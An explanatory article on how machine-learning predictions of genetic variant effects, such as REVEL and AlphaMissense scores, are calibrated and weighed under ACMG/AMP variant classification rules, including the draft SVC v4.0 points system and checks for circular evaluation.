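# Human review of machine-learning predictions of genetic variant effects before they are used in patient care

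## What is a variant effect prediction, and how does it reach a patient's report?

A variant is a place where a person's DNA differs from a shared reference sequence. A variant effect prediction is a computer model's estimate of how likely a small variant is to damage a gene's function or cause disease. Clinical laboratories consult these models, called predictors, when deciding whether a variant explains a patient's illness. A geneticist makes the decision, using other evidence as well.

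Many predictors deal with missense variants, the type that clinical tests report most often, according to *Reclassification of missense variant pathogenicity using ClinGen recommendations*. A gene encodes a protein, which is a chain of amino acids. A missense variant changes one DNA letter so that the cell puts a different amino acid at one position in the chain. Most of these changes have no noticeable effect, but one in a haemoglobin gene causes sickle-cell anaemia.

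A splice-altering variant does its harm at an earlier stage. After copying a gene into RNA, the cell cuts out some stretches and joins the rest. A variant that disrupts a cutting signal or creates a new one can leave out part of the protein or add a piece that does not belong. A single-letter change can be both missense and splice-altering, and a model based only on amino acids will then miss the splicing effect, which may be the worse of the two.

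Researchers predict the effects of genetic variants because the other ways of determining them are slow. Google DeepMind's *A catalogue of genetic mutations to help pinpoint the cause of diseases* (2023) put the number of possible human missense variants at 71 million. Researchers had seen more than 4 million of these in people, but experts had classified only 2% of those as harmful or harmless. Testing a single protein in the laboratory can take months, while a predictor can score every possible variant in advance.

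### From the blood sample to the clinic

The patient in this invented example is a two-year-old girl whose seizures began in infancy. Her paediatrician finds no cause and refers the family to a clinical geneticist. The geneticist takes a family history, records the girl's phenotype (her observed signs, symptoms and test results) and orders sequencing for her and, ideally, both parents. Families often wait a long time to reach this stage. The review *AI in Variant Analysis* (2026) reports average times to a genetic diagnosis of between 4 and 19 years in high-income countries.

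Laboratory staff extract the DNA and run it through a sequencing machine, which produces an enormous number of short, overlapping fragments of text. Software lines these up against the reference and lists the places where the girl differs from it. This step is called variant calling, and machine learning is already well established in it, with tools such as Google's DeepVariant. The laboratory's bioinformaticians run the software, check the quality of its output, and end up with a list of several million variants.

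Software then annotates each variant on the list with the gene it falls in, the change it makes to the protein, how common it is in population databases such as gnomAD, and any classification in ClinVar, the public US database to which laboratories submit their conclusions. The software can also add predictor scores, which is how a prediction enters the girl's case, often without anyone requesting it. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaMissense data integrated into Ensembl, UniProt, DECIPHER and AlphaFold DB* describes how the institute added one model's scores to databases that thousands of researchers use daily. Illumina's *AlphaMissense*, a help page from the sequencing company, covers the same scores in its own annotation software.

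Nobody can read several million entries, so the laboratory filters them. The average person carries more than 9,000 missense variants alone. Filtering by population frequency removes most of the list, because a variant that many healthy people share is unlikely to cause a rare and severe childhood illness. The parents' samples let the analyst pick out variants that neither parent has. Predictor scores help rank the remaining variants, and a low score can push a variant so far down that no person ever looks at it.

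A curator, the laboratory scientist who gathers and weighs the evidence, reviews the few variants that remain. The curator reads published case reports, looks for earlier classifications, checks whether each variant tracks with disease in families, and assigns it a class. In the testing programme described in *Diagnostic yield and clinical relevance of expanded germline genetic testing*, which covered nearly 7,000 people with suspected hereditary breast and ovarian cancer, certified molecular and clinical geneticists did this work. They searched the literature and compared their conclusions with ClinVar and with HGMD, a curated collection of published disease variants.

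A senior laboratory geneticist or laboratory director signs the report, and it goes back to the clinical geneticist who ordered the test. If the report mentions a prediction, it usually does so in one line among the evidence. The clinician considers whether the finding fits the girl's condition and explains it to her parents, often together with a genetic counsellor. Laboratories divide these jobs differently, and in a small one the same person may do several. Many laboratories also send their classification to ClinVar, where the next curator can use it as evidence and developers may later use it to train new predictors.

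### The five classes

The class on the report comes from the ACMG/AMP rules of 2015. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG), a US professional body, wrote them with another, the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP). Laboratories in many countries use these rules, which sort variants into five classes: pathogenic, likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign and benign. Curators choose a class by combining up to 28 types of evidence, including the variant's frequency in the population, its inheritance in families, laboratory experiments and computer predictions. Predictions have two codes, PP3 for a score that suggests the variant is harmful and BP4 for one that suggests it is harmless. The weight each code may carry depends on calibration, which uses variants of known effect to work out how much evidence a given score provides.

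*Is 'likely pathogenic' really 90% likely?* recounts that the committee proposed that "likely" mean more than 90% certainty, and acknowledged that the figure was arbitrary. Its members thought 90% was high enough for a physician to act on, and high enough that laboratories would seldom have to downgrade a variant later. In a survey, 62 of 65 laboratories used the five classes.

A variant that falls short of that certainty in either direction is called a variant of uncertain significance (VUS). The label describes the state of the evidence. A variant with an 85% chance of causing disease and one with a 15% chance both receive it, although a clinician would want to be able to tell them apart.

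VUS are very common. *A comparative survey of functional evidence use in hearing and vision loss* reports that in July 2025 more than 2 million ClinVar variants of all types, 57% of all entries, were either uncertain or had conflicting classifications. Kayaalp, Çil and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence*, report that most missense variants remain VUS, and that missense variants make up about 84% of the most ambiguous VUS, those in the middle of the range. VUS are also common in genes that laboratories have studied for decades. *Pathogenicity Prediction of Missense Variations in Hereditary Cancer Genes* sorted 60,785 ClinVar variants from 63 such genes and found that VUS were the largest group, conflicting classifications were the second largest, and only a small remainder had clear classifications.

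As a result, many patients receive inconclusive reports. Kayaalp and colleagues cite inconclusive rates of 76.2% for large gene panels and 22.5% for sequencing of all genes or the whole genome, and attribute them largely to VUS. When new evidence moves a VUS up to likely pathogenic or pathogenic, the change takes 19 months on average. Laboratories want better predictors mainly because a score is available immediately.

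### How the models arrive at a score

Livesey and Walsh's *Variant Effect Predictors*, an online guide, advises anyone choosing a predictor to first check what question its developers built it to answer. That question depends heavily on the training data.

The most direct approach is to train on variants whose effect is already known. Ioannidis, Rothstein and colleagues (2016), in *REVEL*, assembled missense variants that cause disease and rare ones that appear harmless. They scored each variant with thirteen older tools, many of which measure how little a position has changed during evolution. They then fitted a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, to learn which combinations of these scores go with disease. REVEL's output runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of trees that vote for "pathogenic". The weakness of this approach is that people assigned the training labels, sometimes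 with the help of earlier predictors, so mistakes in the labels pass into the model. Testing the model against the same databases can also overstate its accuracy.

Protein language models use no disease labels at all. ESM1b, which has 650 million parameters, learned from about 250 million protein sequences across all forms of life. In training, its developers hid amino acids at random and had the model fill the gaps, much as one might train a model of English on sentences with missing words. After enough of this the model gives, for any position in any protein, a probability for each of the twenty amino acids. Brandes, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Genome-wide prediction of disease variant effects with a deep protein language model*, turned those probabilities into a variant score:

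score = log (probability of the new amino acid ÷ probability of the usual one)

A score near zero means the new amino acid fits the position about as well as the old one. At −7.5, the cut-off that Brandes and colleagues used, the model rates the new amino acid roughly 1,800 times less probable than the old one. That cut-off correctly classified 81% of known pathogenic variants and 82% of benign ones.

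Nearly all of the girl's 9,000 missense variants are harmless, so even those rates would produce many false alarms. If ESM1b wrongly flagged 18% of the harmless ones, the laboratory would have more than 1,600 false alarms to review. A stricter cut-off with a 5% false alarm rate would still leave about 450, and at that setting the model caught only 60% of the pathogenic variants in ClinVar. The estimate is crude because filtering by population frequency removes many false alarms beforehand, but no laboratory could diagnose her from this score alone.

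The score also depends on which version of the protein the software uses. Cells make several versions, or isoforms, of many proteins by splicing the same gene's RNA in different ways. Brandes and colleagues found about 1.8 million possible missense variants that ESM1b rated likely benign in one isoform and likely pathogenic in another.

AlphaMissense, which Google DeepMind released in 2023, adds protein structure and population data. Its developers started from AlphaFold, their model for predicting protein shapes, and adjusted it using rough labels. They treated variants that are common in humans and closely related primates as benign, and unobserved variants as pathogenic. The second assumption is false for many individual variants, because many harmless changes are rare, but it works as a tendency because natural selection removes harmful variants from the population. Kayaalp and colleagues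 point out that a model tuned this way is poor at recognising variants that are both common and damaging.

AlphaMissense scores run from 0 to 1. Google DeepMind classified all 71 million possible variants as likely benign (57%), likely pathogenic (32%) or uncertain (11%), using cut-offs that gave 90% precision on a database of known disease variants. AlphaMissense's "likely pathogenic" is a model's output for a protein change, whereas the same term on a laboratory report means that a curator has combined several kinds of evidence and judged the variant more than 90% likely to cause disease. The 90% precision does not apply to a patient's variants, because precision depends on the share of variants that are harmful, which is much lower in one person's genome than in the test database.

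All of these models work on proteins, but about 98% of the genome lies outside the protein-coding regions. Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome takes DNA sequence as input and predicts molecular effects, such as changes in splicing or gene activity, across hundreds of cell types and tissues. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026) announced ready-made predictions for all 9 billion possible single-letter changes in the human genome, together with one summary score that also draws on AlphaMissense. Researchers at the Broad Institute and their colleagues used that score to re-rank variants that earlier work on unsolved rare diseases had passed over. They found one in *DNM1*, a gene strongly linked to a severe childhood epilepsy. The model predicted that the variant creates a false splice site and so lengthens the protein, and laboratory experiments confirmed this prediction. The invented girl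 could have had such a variant, and a missense predictor would not have helped her.

### What the developers say about clinical use

The companies that make these models tell people not to rely on them for patients. Google DeepMind wrote in 2023 that AlphaMissense predictions "are not designed to be used in the clinic directly" and that users should interpret them alongside other evidence. Illumina's help page repeats a notice that the predictions are not medical advice and are not approved for clinical use. The Atlas announcement states that AlphaGenome "has not been validated for, and is not approved for, any clinical use." Žiga Avsec, who leads Google DeepMind's genomics work, told Scientific American that predicting how a disease manifests from the genome is extremely hard and that AlphaGenome cannot do it.

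These notices have limited practical effect. Curators still see the scores, and the ACMG/AMP framework allows their use as evidence whatever the developer intended. Since the developers disclaim clinical use, the laboratory has to work out for itself whether a score is good enough for a given gene and patient.

### Why a score is not a diagnosis

None of the missense models described here takes information about the patient as input, so the girl's score is the same as it would be for a healthy adult with the same variant.

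The patient's phenotype has to fit the gene. Even a severely damaging variant in a gene for hearing loss does not explain seizures. When the gene does fit, damage to a protein is still not the same as disease in a person, a distinction Kayaalp and colleagues stress. The National Academies' workshop record *Exploring Applications of AI in Genomics and Precision Health* (2026) includes an example from Kyle Farh of Illumina, who compared scores from the company's predictor PrimateAI-3D with cholesterol levels in UK Biobank volunteers. High scores in the gene *LDLR* were associated with raised LDL cholesterol, but high scores in *PCSK9* were associated with lowered cholesterol, because losing that protein protects people. Treating a high *PCSK9* score as a diagnosis of disease would therefore have been a mistake.

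Inheritance matters just as much, because many diseases are recessive. A person falls ill with a recessive disease only when both copies of the gene are faulty. With only one damaging variant in such a gene, the girl would be a healthy carrier, so the laboratory has to check whether she has a second variant and whether the two came from different parents. *Non-isolated tetralogy of fallot (TOF+)*, a study of children with a heart defect and other anomalies, counted a pathogenic variant on one copy and a VUS on the other as a probable diagnosis if the gene was recessive and matched the child's features. If the first variant was likely pathogenic instead of pathogenic, the diagnosis was provisional.

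Penetrance is the share of people carrying a variant who develop the disease. *Partially functional hypomorphic missense variants in BRCA2 are reduced penetrance pathogenic variants* examined 70 variants that leave the breast cancer gene *BRCA2* working at reduced strength. Clinical laboratories had reported 55 of them to ClinVar and had consistently called 42 of those VUS. A middling predictor score does not measure this kind of in-between risk. A 0.5 from AlphaMissense means that the model cannot classify the variant as benign or pathogenic, not that half of the carriers will fall ill. A woman deciding about preventive surgery needs an estimate of her own risk, which has to come from studies of carriers and from her family history.

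## How much may a prediction count towards a classification?

The 2015 ACMG/AMP rules let a prediction count for very little. *Standards and Guidelines for the Interpretation of Sequence Variants* (Richards, Aziz and colleagues, 2015) graded evidence of harm as supporting, moderate, strong or very strong. It put computer predictions of harm in the weakest of these grades, under the code PP3, and predictions of harmlessness in the weakest benign grade, under BP4. A curator could apply PP3 or BP4 only once per variant, and only if every program the laboratory had run gave the same answer. A curator could never classify a variant on a prediction alone.

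The caution made sense at the time because most missense programs were 65–80% accurate on known disease variants and predicted that too many harmless changes were damaging. Many also used the same data, so agreement among five programs might amount to only one piece of evidence.

The rules named no preferred program and no score at which a prediction began to count. Laboratories chose their own, often using cut-offs that the developers suggested. A laboratory that ran two programs could therefore apply PP3 to a variant when a laboratory that ran six could not, because one of the six gave a different result.

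The working group had also considered assigning points to each type of evidence and classifying variants by their total. Most respondents at a 2013 workshop preferred this, but the group rejected it because points would imply a precision that the science did not yet support. It instead published a list of permitted combinations. For example, a variant is likely pathogenic if it has one strong and one moderate piece of evidence, or three moderate pieces.

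### The odds behind the rules

In 2018 Sean Tavtigian of the University of Utah and colleagues showed that these combinations nearly match rules derived from probabilities. Their Bayesian version starts with an estimate of how likely the variant is to be pathogenic (the prior probability) and revises it with each piece of evidence.

The calculation starts from a 10% prior probability that a variant is pathogenic, a figure that came from clinical experience. The arithmetic is easier in odds, so 10% becomes 1 to 9. Each piece of evidence that the variant is pathogenic multiplies the odds by a factor, which is how many times more often that evidence turns up with pathogenic variants than with benign ones. Laner's 2026 teaching slides, *The ACMG/AMP Recommendations for Variant Classification*, give the factors as 350 for very strong evidence, 18.7 for strong, 4.33 for moderate and 2.08 for supporting.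 Each factor is the square root of the one before. Evidence that the variant is benign divides the odds instead.

Two years later the same line of work produced the points system that the 2015 group had rejected. *Fitting a naturally scaled point system to the ACMG/AMP variant classification guidelines* (2020) assigned 1 point to supporting evidence, 2 to moderate, 4 to strong and 8 to very strong, with minus signs for benign evidence. The factor for any total of n points is:

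odds factor = 350^(n/8)

Multiplying powers of the same number means adding their exponents, so a curator can add points without working with the odds directly. To convert the factor to a probability, the curator multiplies it by 1/9 and divides the result by the result plus one.

A total of 6 points multiplies the odds by about 81, bringing them to 9 to 1. That is a probability of 90%, the threshold for likely pathogenic. A total of 10 gives 99.4%, enough for pathogenic. Totals from 0 to 5 are VUS and cover probabilities from 10% to 81%. Negative totals fall in the benign classes. In the 2018 version, benign meant a probability under 0.1%, which requires a total of −7 or lower.

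The points match the 2015 list closely but not perfectly. Five of the list's six combinations for likely pathogenic start at exactly 6 points. The sixth, one very strong and one moderate piece of evidence, totals 10 points, which should make the variant pathogenic. The list also accepts two strong pieces as enough for pathogenic, although they total only 8 points, or a 97.5% probability of pathogenicity.

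Points also make mistakes easier to spot. Laner's slides include a variant that someone had called likely pathogenic based on a second variant on the other copy of the gene (PM3), rarity in the population (PM2) and a prediction that it was harmless (BP4). These add up to 2 points, which makes the variant a VUS with little evidence that it is pathogenic.

The main weakness of the points system is its prior. The 2020 paper acknowledges that the points lock in a narrow range of priors, and that users may not notice there is a prior. *acmgscaler*, a description of calibration software, notes that the prior may differ substantially between genes and even between phenotypes. Six points correspond to an odds factor of 81, which raises a prior of 4.41% to 79% and a prior of 30% to 97%.

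### Turning a score into points

The 2015 guidelines gave software predictions in general the weakest grade of evidence, but a prediction can count for more if its odds are high enough. If a score of 0.95 occurs 20 times more often among pathogenic variants than among benign ones, it is strong evidence. This ratio has to be measured for each predictor.

Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022) calibrated thirteen predictors in *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification*. They worked with ClinGen, a US-funded programme whose expert panels classify variants and refine the classification rules. Their main test set held 11,834 rare missense variants that ClinVar listed as pathogenic, likely pathogenic, benign or likely benign at the end of 2019. To keep the test fair, they removed variants that developers had used to train the predictors, wherever they could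 find lists of those variants.

Nearly half the variants in that set were harmful, a far higher share than a laboratory sees in practice. To estimate a realistic share, Pejaver and colleagues used rare missense variants from gnomAD, a population database. They took known pathogenic variants one at a time, found the most similar gnomAD variant and removed it. Eventually the good matches ran out and the quality of the matches dropped abruptly. The fraction of gnomAD variants removed by that point, 4.41%, was their estimate of the share that are pathogenic.

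They then examined each predictor score by score. To rate a REVEL score of 0.80, for instance, they looked only at variants with scores close to 0.80, widening the window until it held at least 100 ClinVar variants and 3% of the gnomAD ones. They counted the pathogenic and benign variants in the window, giving each benign variant extra weight (about 20, calculated from their counts) to correct for ClinVar's surplus of pathogenic ones.

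The weighting greatly affects the estimated probability that a variant is pathogenic. In a window of scores with 90 pathogenic and 10 benign variants, the unweighted probability is 90%. If each benign variant counts 20 times, the probability falls to about 31%, which is moderate evidence. With the same weighting, strong evidence would need about 97 pathogenic variants out of 100.

Using a narrow window also stops a variant just over a cut-off from getting credit for much higher scores. A simpler method would average everything above the cut-off and count 0.65 and 0.99 the same. Pejaver and colleagues also repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamplings of the data and set each threshold at the cautious end of the results. They checked the thresholds against 9,114 variants that were new to ClinVar in 2020. Among the predictors that reached the strong grade, scores in the strong range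 multiplied the odds by between 39 and 57, more than the study required.

Four predictors (REVEL, BayesDel, MutPred2 and VEST4) gave strong evidence of harm at their highest scores. *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification* (Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues, 2025) repeated the procedure for newer models and added AlphaMissense, ESM1b and VARITY_R to the list. It also calculated thresholds for 3 points, a level that the 2015 grades do not have. The table gives the paper's thresholds for two predictors. The last column shows the probability that a variant is harmful, given a starting probability of 10% and no other evidence.

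| Points | REVEL score | AlphaMissense score | Odds factor | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | 0.932 or more | 0.990 or more | 18.7 | 68% |
| +3 | 0.879–0.931 | 0.972–0.989 | 9.0 | 50% |
| +2 | 0.773–0.878 | 0.906–0.971 | 4.33 | 32% |
| +1 | 0.644–0.772 | 0.792–0.905 | 2.08 | 19% |
| 0 | 0.291–0.643 | 0.170–0.791 | 1 | 10% |
| −1 | 0.184–0.290 | 0.100–0.169 | 1/2.08 | 5% |
| −2 | 0.053–0.183 | 0.071–0.099 | 1/4.33 | 2.5% |
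| −3 | 0.017–0.052 | 0.070 or less | 1/9.0 | 1.2% |
| −4 | 0.016 or less | not reached | 1/18.7 | 0.6% |

A variant that only just meets the developers' own cut-offs earns no points. Google DeepMind's cut-off for "likely pathogenic" was 0.564, which is well inside AlphaMissense's zero-point range. Brandes and colleagues used −7.5 for ESM1b, whereas a variant needs −10.7 or lower for a single point. Both cut-offs work reasonably well on databases of known variants, but most of the variants a laboratory has to judge are harmless, so more of those flagged will be false positives.

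Three older programs that laboratories still use widely, SIFT, PolyPhen-2 and CADD, did no better. At their default cut-offs they classified between 29% and 65% of the gnomAD variants as damaging, although only an estimated 4.41% are. CADD's default score of 20 was moderate evidence that a variant is harmless, so a laboratory applying PP3 at that score was counting evidence of harmlessness as evidence of harm. Pejaver and colleagues also tried counting a variant only when the programs agreed, as the 2015 rules encouraged, but no combination of the three reached even the supporting grade at the default cut-offs.

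The newer models improved only modestly on the older ones. AlphaMissense gave at least one point towards harm to 12.5% of the gnomAD variants, compared with 13.3% for REVEL, a 2016 model. Bergquist and colleagues left out EVE, another recent model, because it had no scores for about half of the benign variants in their set.

All these thresholds apply across the genome but can fail in particular genes, so a laboratory has to check them for the genes it tests.

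### A worked example

Suppose the two-year-old girl with seizures has a missense variant in a gene known to cause epilepsy, and REVEL scores it at 0.95. This is above the 0.932 threshold for the strong grade of PP3, so the variant gets 4 points. This evidence multiplies the odds that the variant is pathogenic by 18.7, raising them from 1:9 to about 2:1, a probability of about 68%. The variant remains a VUS. A score of 0.99 would give the same result, because REVEL never reaches the very strong grade for harm.

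Pejaver and colleagues give a 61% probability of pathogenicity for strong evidence instead of 68%, which can confuse anyone who reads both sources. They started from their own prior estimate of 4.41% and therefore required a larger factor for each grade of evidence, 33.5 for strong. On both scales, 6 points correspond to 90%, the threshold for likely pathogenic. A curator who uses 18.7 for a REVEL score of 0.95 is, if anything, understating the strength of evidence found in the calibration.

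The girl needs two more points, which testing her parents could provide. If neither parent has the variant, it probably arose for the first time in her, and the 2015 rules count that as moderate evidence when the laboratory has not confirmed that they are her biological parents. Those two points would bring the total to 6 and the probability that the variant is pathogenic to about 90%, so it would be classified as likely pathogenic.

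Richards and colleagues say that the argument from a new variant works best when the illness points to one gene, and is weaker for a child with non-specific features. A careful curator might therefore hesitate to rely on it for an infant with seizures, which have many causes.

If the laboratory confirms parentage, the new variant counts as strong evidence and the total is 8 points. The variant is pathogenic under the 2015 list, because two strong pieces of evidence are enough, but only likely pathogenic under the points system. Laboratories therefore need to decide which method to use before they receive a case like this.

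Few variants reach the strong grade of evidence on a prediction score. *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* found that rare-disease patients had a median of one missense variant in disease genes that reached this grade.

Calling a variant harmless takes less evidence than calling it harmful, because the starting probability that it is harmful is only 10%. The 2015 list requires two supporting pieces of evidence for likely benign. Pejaver and colleagues suggested, as an interim measure, that one BP4 at moderate strength should be enough. A REVEL score of 0.183 or lower could then make a variant likely benign with no other evidence, which is hard to reconcile with the 2015 rule that a prediction must never be the only evidence.

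### Counting evidence once

Adding points is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent. If two of them measure the same thing, the total overstates the strength of the evidence. This matters much more now that a prediction can be worth 4 points instead of 1.

The clearest overlap is with PM1, the code for a variant in a mutational hot spot or a critical part of the protein. Such places usually change little during evolution, and predictors use that information. Pejaver and colleagues therefore recommend limiting PP3 and PM1 to a combined 4 points. Under this limit, if the girl's two extra points had come from PM1 instead of her parents' samples, her total would have stayed at 4 and the variant would still be a VUS.

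Population frequency is easier to separate from a prediction. A laboratory may add the codes for rare or unexpectedly common variants to PP3 and BP4 without limit, provided that the predictor does not use frequency directly. Bergquist and colleagues declined to calibrate models that rely on frequency, partly to avoid counting it twice. REVEL meets the condition, as does BayesDel with its frequency option switched off. AlphaMissense is a less clear case, because its developers used frequency in humans and primates to label the training data.

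Pejaver and colleagues also advise against adding a model of one mechanism, such as the stability of the folded protein, to a general missense predictor, because the general predictor usually captures much of the same damage. They did not test how to combine missense and splicing predictions.

Double counting can also happen through ClinVar. If one laboratory classifies a variant mainly because of its REVEL score, and a second laboratory cites that classification and also adds the REVEL score, the second laboratory has counted the score twice. Pejaver and colleagues want submitters to record the predictor, its version and the raw score, so that later users and anyone recalibrating the models can see where the evidence came from.

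Suppose REVEL gives a variant 0.60, which counts for no points, and AlphaMissense gives it 0.93, which counts for 2. A curator who checks both and reports the more useful score cannot treat it as 2 points of evidence, because the thresholds were set for using a single predictor on every variant.

Each of the four predictors that Pejaver and colleagues recommended put between 1.4% and 1.7% of gnomAD variants in the strong range. Using the strongest of the four results for each variant could raise that share to as much as 6% if the predictors never put the same variant in that range. Six percent is more than the estimated share of variants that are harmful. In practice the predictors agree on many variants, so the true figure would be lower but still too high.

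The recommended remedy is to choose one predictor before seeing any scores, and preferably before seeing the other evidence. The laboratory then uses it for every gene except those for which an expert panel has recommended a different predictor or threshold. Panel members have done this for *RYR1*, a gene involved in malignant hyperthermia, a dangerous reaction to anaesthetics. If the chosen predictor never gives more than 2 points, even a very high score counts for only 2.

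Good predictors disagree fairly often. *Machine Learning Triage of LDLR Variants of Uncertain Significance* (2026) applied a combined REVEL and AlphaMissense rule to 1,092 variants of uncertain significance in *LDLR*, a gene that affects cholesterol levels. The two models conflicted on 99 variants, about one in six of those that had enough predictions to compare. A laboratory that had chosen REVEL beforehand would use REVEL's points for those 99.

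### The draft fourth version

The ACMG and AMP are rewriting the 2015 rules together with ClinGen and the College of American Pathologists. The new version, SVC v4.0 ("sequence variant classification"), keeps the five classes but uses points from the start. According to Laner's slides, the new version's goals include avoiding double counting, giving guidance on combining evidence for and against harm, and settling ambiguities in how curators apply the codes.

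The thresholds for likely pathogenic (6 to 9 points) and pathogenic (10 or more) are unchanged. Benign now requires a probability of pathogenicity under 1% instead of 0.1%, so −4 points are enough. Likely benign runs from −1 to −3 points, so one supporting piece of evidence is now enough where two used to be needed.

*Adapt to ACMG Sequence Variant Classification (SVC) 4.0*, a planning note by the developers of the variant interpretation program ELLA, describes how an earlier draft handled missense variants. The curator checks which versions of the protein contain the variant, chooses the predictor for that gene before the assessment, converts the score to points with the calibrated thresholds, and then compares the variant with others nearby. The curator also assesses splicing. Only the missense or the splicing result may count, whichever gives the higher score towards harm. This rule settles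 a question that the 2022 recommendations left open.

Laner counts rarity as 1 point under current practice, but it is worth 0 in the draft that ELLA's developers describe, so a variant that now reaches 6 points partly because it is rare would fall to 5. A variant that is too common for its disease loses points: 1 if it is up to three times as frequent as expected, 3 if up to ten times, and 6 beyond that. The girl's REVEL score of 0.95 would be worth 4 points, but if her variant were more than ten times as frequent as expected, the total would be −2 and the variant would be classified as likely benign. Under the 2015 rules, contradictory evidence like this made a variant a VUS by default.

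The draft also splits VUS into low (0–1 points), mid (2–3) and high (4–5). A variant with a REVEL score of 0.95 and no other evidence would be a high VUS. British cancer geneticists already use point totals in a similar way. *Combining evidence for and against pathogenicity for variants in cancer susceptibility genes* points out that the totals also separate stronger from weaker likely pathogenic results, which matters in prenatal testing, where some argue for requiring stronger evidence.

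ClinGen's *ACMGv4 Variant Pathogenicity Profile*, a draft data model, groups the evidence into human observations, the specificity of the gene or region, and functional and predictive data. Each group has its own total, capped to limit how much overlapping evidence can add.

Even with the caps, predictions may count for much more than they did in 2015. *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification* (Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues) lists a missense test variant that reaches 8 points, well into likely pathogenic, on predictive data alone. A calibrated score gives at most 4, so the rest presumably comes from related steps such as the comparison with known harmful variants nearby. Another test variant becomes likely benign on a single point of predictive evidence, and 42% of the pilot's curators disagreed with that result. The classification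 is arithmetically correct, since −1 point leaves a probability of about 5%, between the 1% and 10% thresholds. That doesn't settle whether a laboratory should tell a family that a variant is likely benign because of one computer score, and the curators' unease seems reasonable.

SVC v4.0 does not appear to have been published by the start of December 2026. ELLA's developers had expected it in 2024. The change log for ClinGen's pilot calculator, *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News*, records a first launch in April 2025 and the start of a third pilot phase on 14 July 2026, four months later than planned. On 23 July ClinGen was still changing how the calculator compares splicing points with the others. At the end of November the latest entry was dated 24 July, and the log listed no final release. On the calculator's page, ClinGen labels the framework a draft and says that the tool is not for clinical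 use.

Until the final version of SVC v4.0 appears, laboratories classify patients' variants with the 2015 rules and their later refinements. For a missense prediction, that means ClinGen's thresholds and the 4-point limit on PP3 and PM1 together. Converting the scores should be the easy part of the switch. *Expanding and automating the calibration of computational tools for clinical variant classification* describes software, written by Pejaver's group, that turns the scores of calibrated predictors into SVC v4.0 points.

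## What should be checked before a predictor is used on patients?

ClinGen's genome-wide thresholds reflect a predictor's overall performance across all disease genes. A laboratory has to find out whether they hold for the genes and patients it tests and the software it uses. Five checks cover most of what can go wrong. The test data need checking first, because variants the model was trained on would make every later check unreliable too.

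Published recommendations cover only some of these checks. ClinGen advises laboratories to use calibrated thresholds and choose one predictor in advance, and it accepts gene-specific thresholds where they suit a gene better. *Guidelines for releasing a variant effect predictor* states that a fair test must leave out the variants used in training. The checks on ancestry and disease mechanism, and the monitoring of updates, are reasonable inferences from research. Legal duties to validate a test also apply.

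### Test on variants the model has not seen

A predictor looks better than it is if its training data overlap with the test data. Researchers call this circularity, and *Variant effect predictor correlation with functional assays is reflective of clinical classification* (Livesey and Marsh, 2025) describes two forms. In variant-level circularity, the test includes variants that the developers trained on, so the model may have memorized their classifications. In gene-level circularity, the test variants are new but come from genes in the training data, and the model has learned which genes usually have harmful variants.

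The gene-level form is harder to spot. Suppose ClinVar lists 100 variants in gene A, 90 of them pathogenic, and 100 in gene B, 10 of them pathogenic. A model that scores every variant in A at 0.9 and every variant in B at 0.1 classifies 90% of them correctly. It will also do well on new variants from the same two genes, as long as the proportions hold. Yet it cannot tell a pathogenic variant in gene A from a benign one, which is what a curator assessing a patient's variant in that gene needs to know.

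*Critical assessment of missense variant effect predictors on disease-relevant variant data* (Rastogi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses almost exactly this model as a baseline. The baseline gave every variant in a gene the same score, the share of that gene's previously known variants that were pathogenic. It reached an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.88 for AlphaMissense on the same test. AUROC is the chance that a random pathogenic variant scores higher than a random benign one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

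That test covered 60 predictors and 10,456 variants. To keep out training data, Rastogi and colleagues used only variants that databases had newly classified between November 2021 and April 2023, and dropped any at the same position as a previously known variant. They then kept equal numbers of pathogenic and benign variants in each gene, which makes the baseline useless. Many of the predictors that combine other tools' scores did worse on this balanced set, but AlphaMissense and ESM1b, whose developers used no disease labels, did not.

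A cut-off date does not remove all data leakage. Some ClinVar classifications rest partly on REVEL scores, so testing REVEL on those entries partly compares it with itself. Rastogi and colleagues warn that this may already inflate results for recently classified variants.

Livesey and Marsh avoided relying on the labels by comparing 97 predictors with laboratory measurements of 207,460 variants in 36 proteins. They also ran a conventional test on ClinVar and gnomAD variants, without removing those used to train the predictors. SNPred and MetaRNN came first and second in the conventional test, but 13th and 18th against the laboratory data. Some of that drop may be because a laboratory experiment does not always measure the function that matters in disease. But predictors trained without human variant data ranked almost identically in both tests, which suggests that circularity was the main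 cause.

Population data can leak as well. *Integrating 730,947 exome sequences with clinical literature improves gene discovery* compares the number of variants in gnomAD with the number expected by chance. Variants that leave the protein unchanged appear at about the expected rate, but variants that AlphaMissense rated only weakly harmful appeared 16% more often than expected. Variants rated the same way by ESM1v, a language model trained without human population data, appeared 7% less often than expected. AlphaMissense probably learned, in part, which variants gnomAD contains.

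Kayaalp and colleagues tried to avoid clinical labels altogether by training their predictor, FuncVEP, on whether a variant damages a protein instead of whether a laboratory called it pathogenic. The training set held 18,556 missense variants from 1,576 genes, about half damaging and half neutral. The labels came from large-scale experiments, published studies and descriptions of experiments in ClinVar submissions. They balanced damaging and neutral variants within genes, so that the model could not score well from the gene alone, and left out allele frequency and splicing scores. In versions of FuncVEP that take other predictors' scores as inputs, they deleted a predictor's score for any variant used to train that predictor.

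They also trained a counterpart model, ClinVEP, on the same inputs but with clinical classifications as labels. The table gives each model's AUROC on the two kinds of test.

| Model | Clinical test | Functional test |
|---|---|---|
| FuncVEP, all inputs | 0.993 | 0.97 |
| FuncVEP, without clinically trained predictors as inputs | 0.972 | 0.96 |
| FuncVEP, without any other predictors as inputs | 0.948 | 0.95 |
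| ClinVEP, all inputs | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Best existing tool | 0.992 (ClinPred) | 0.87 (a combination of CADD, DEOGEN2 and REVEL) |

ClinVEP's perfect score on clinical data and its drop on experimental data are what one would expect from a model that has learned patterns specific to a database. FuncVEP's score drops much less between the two kinds of test.

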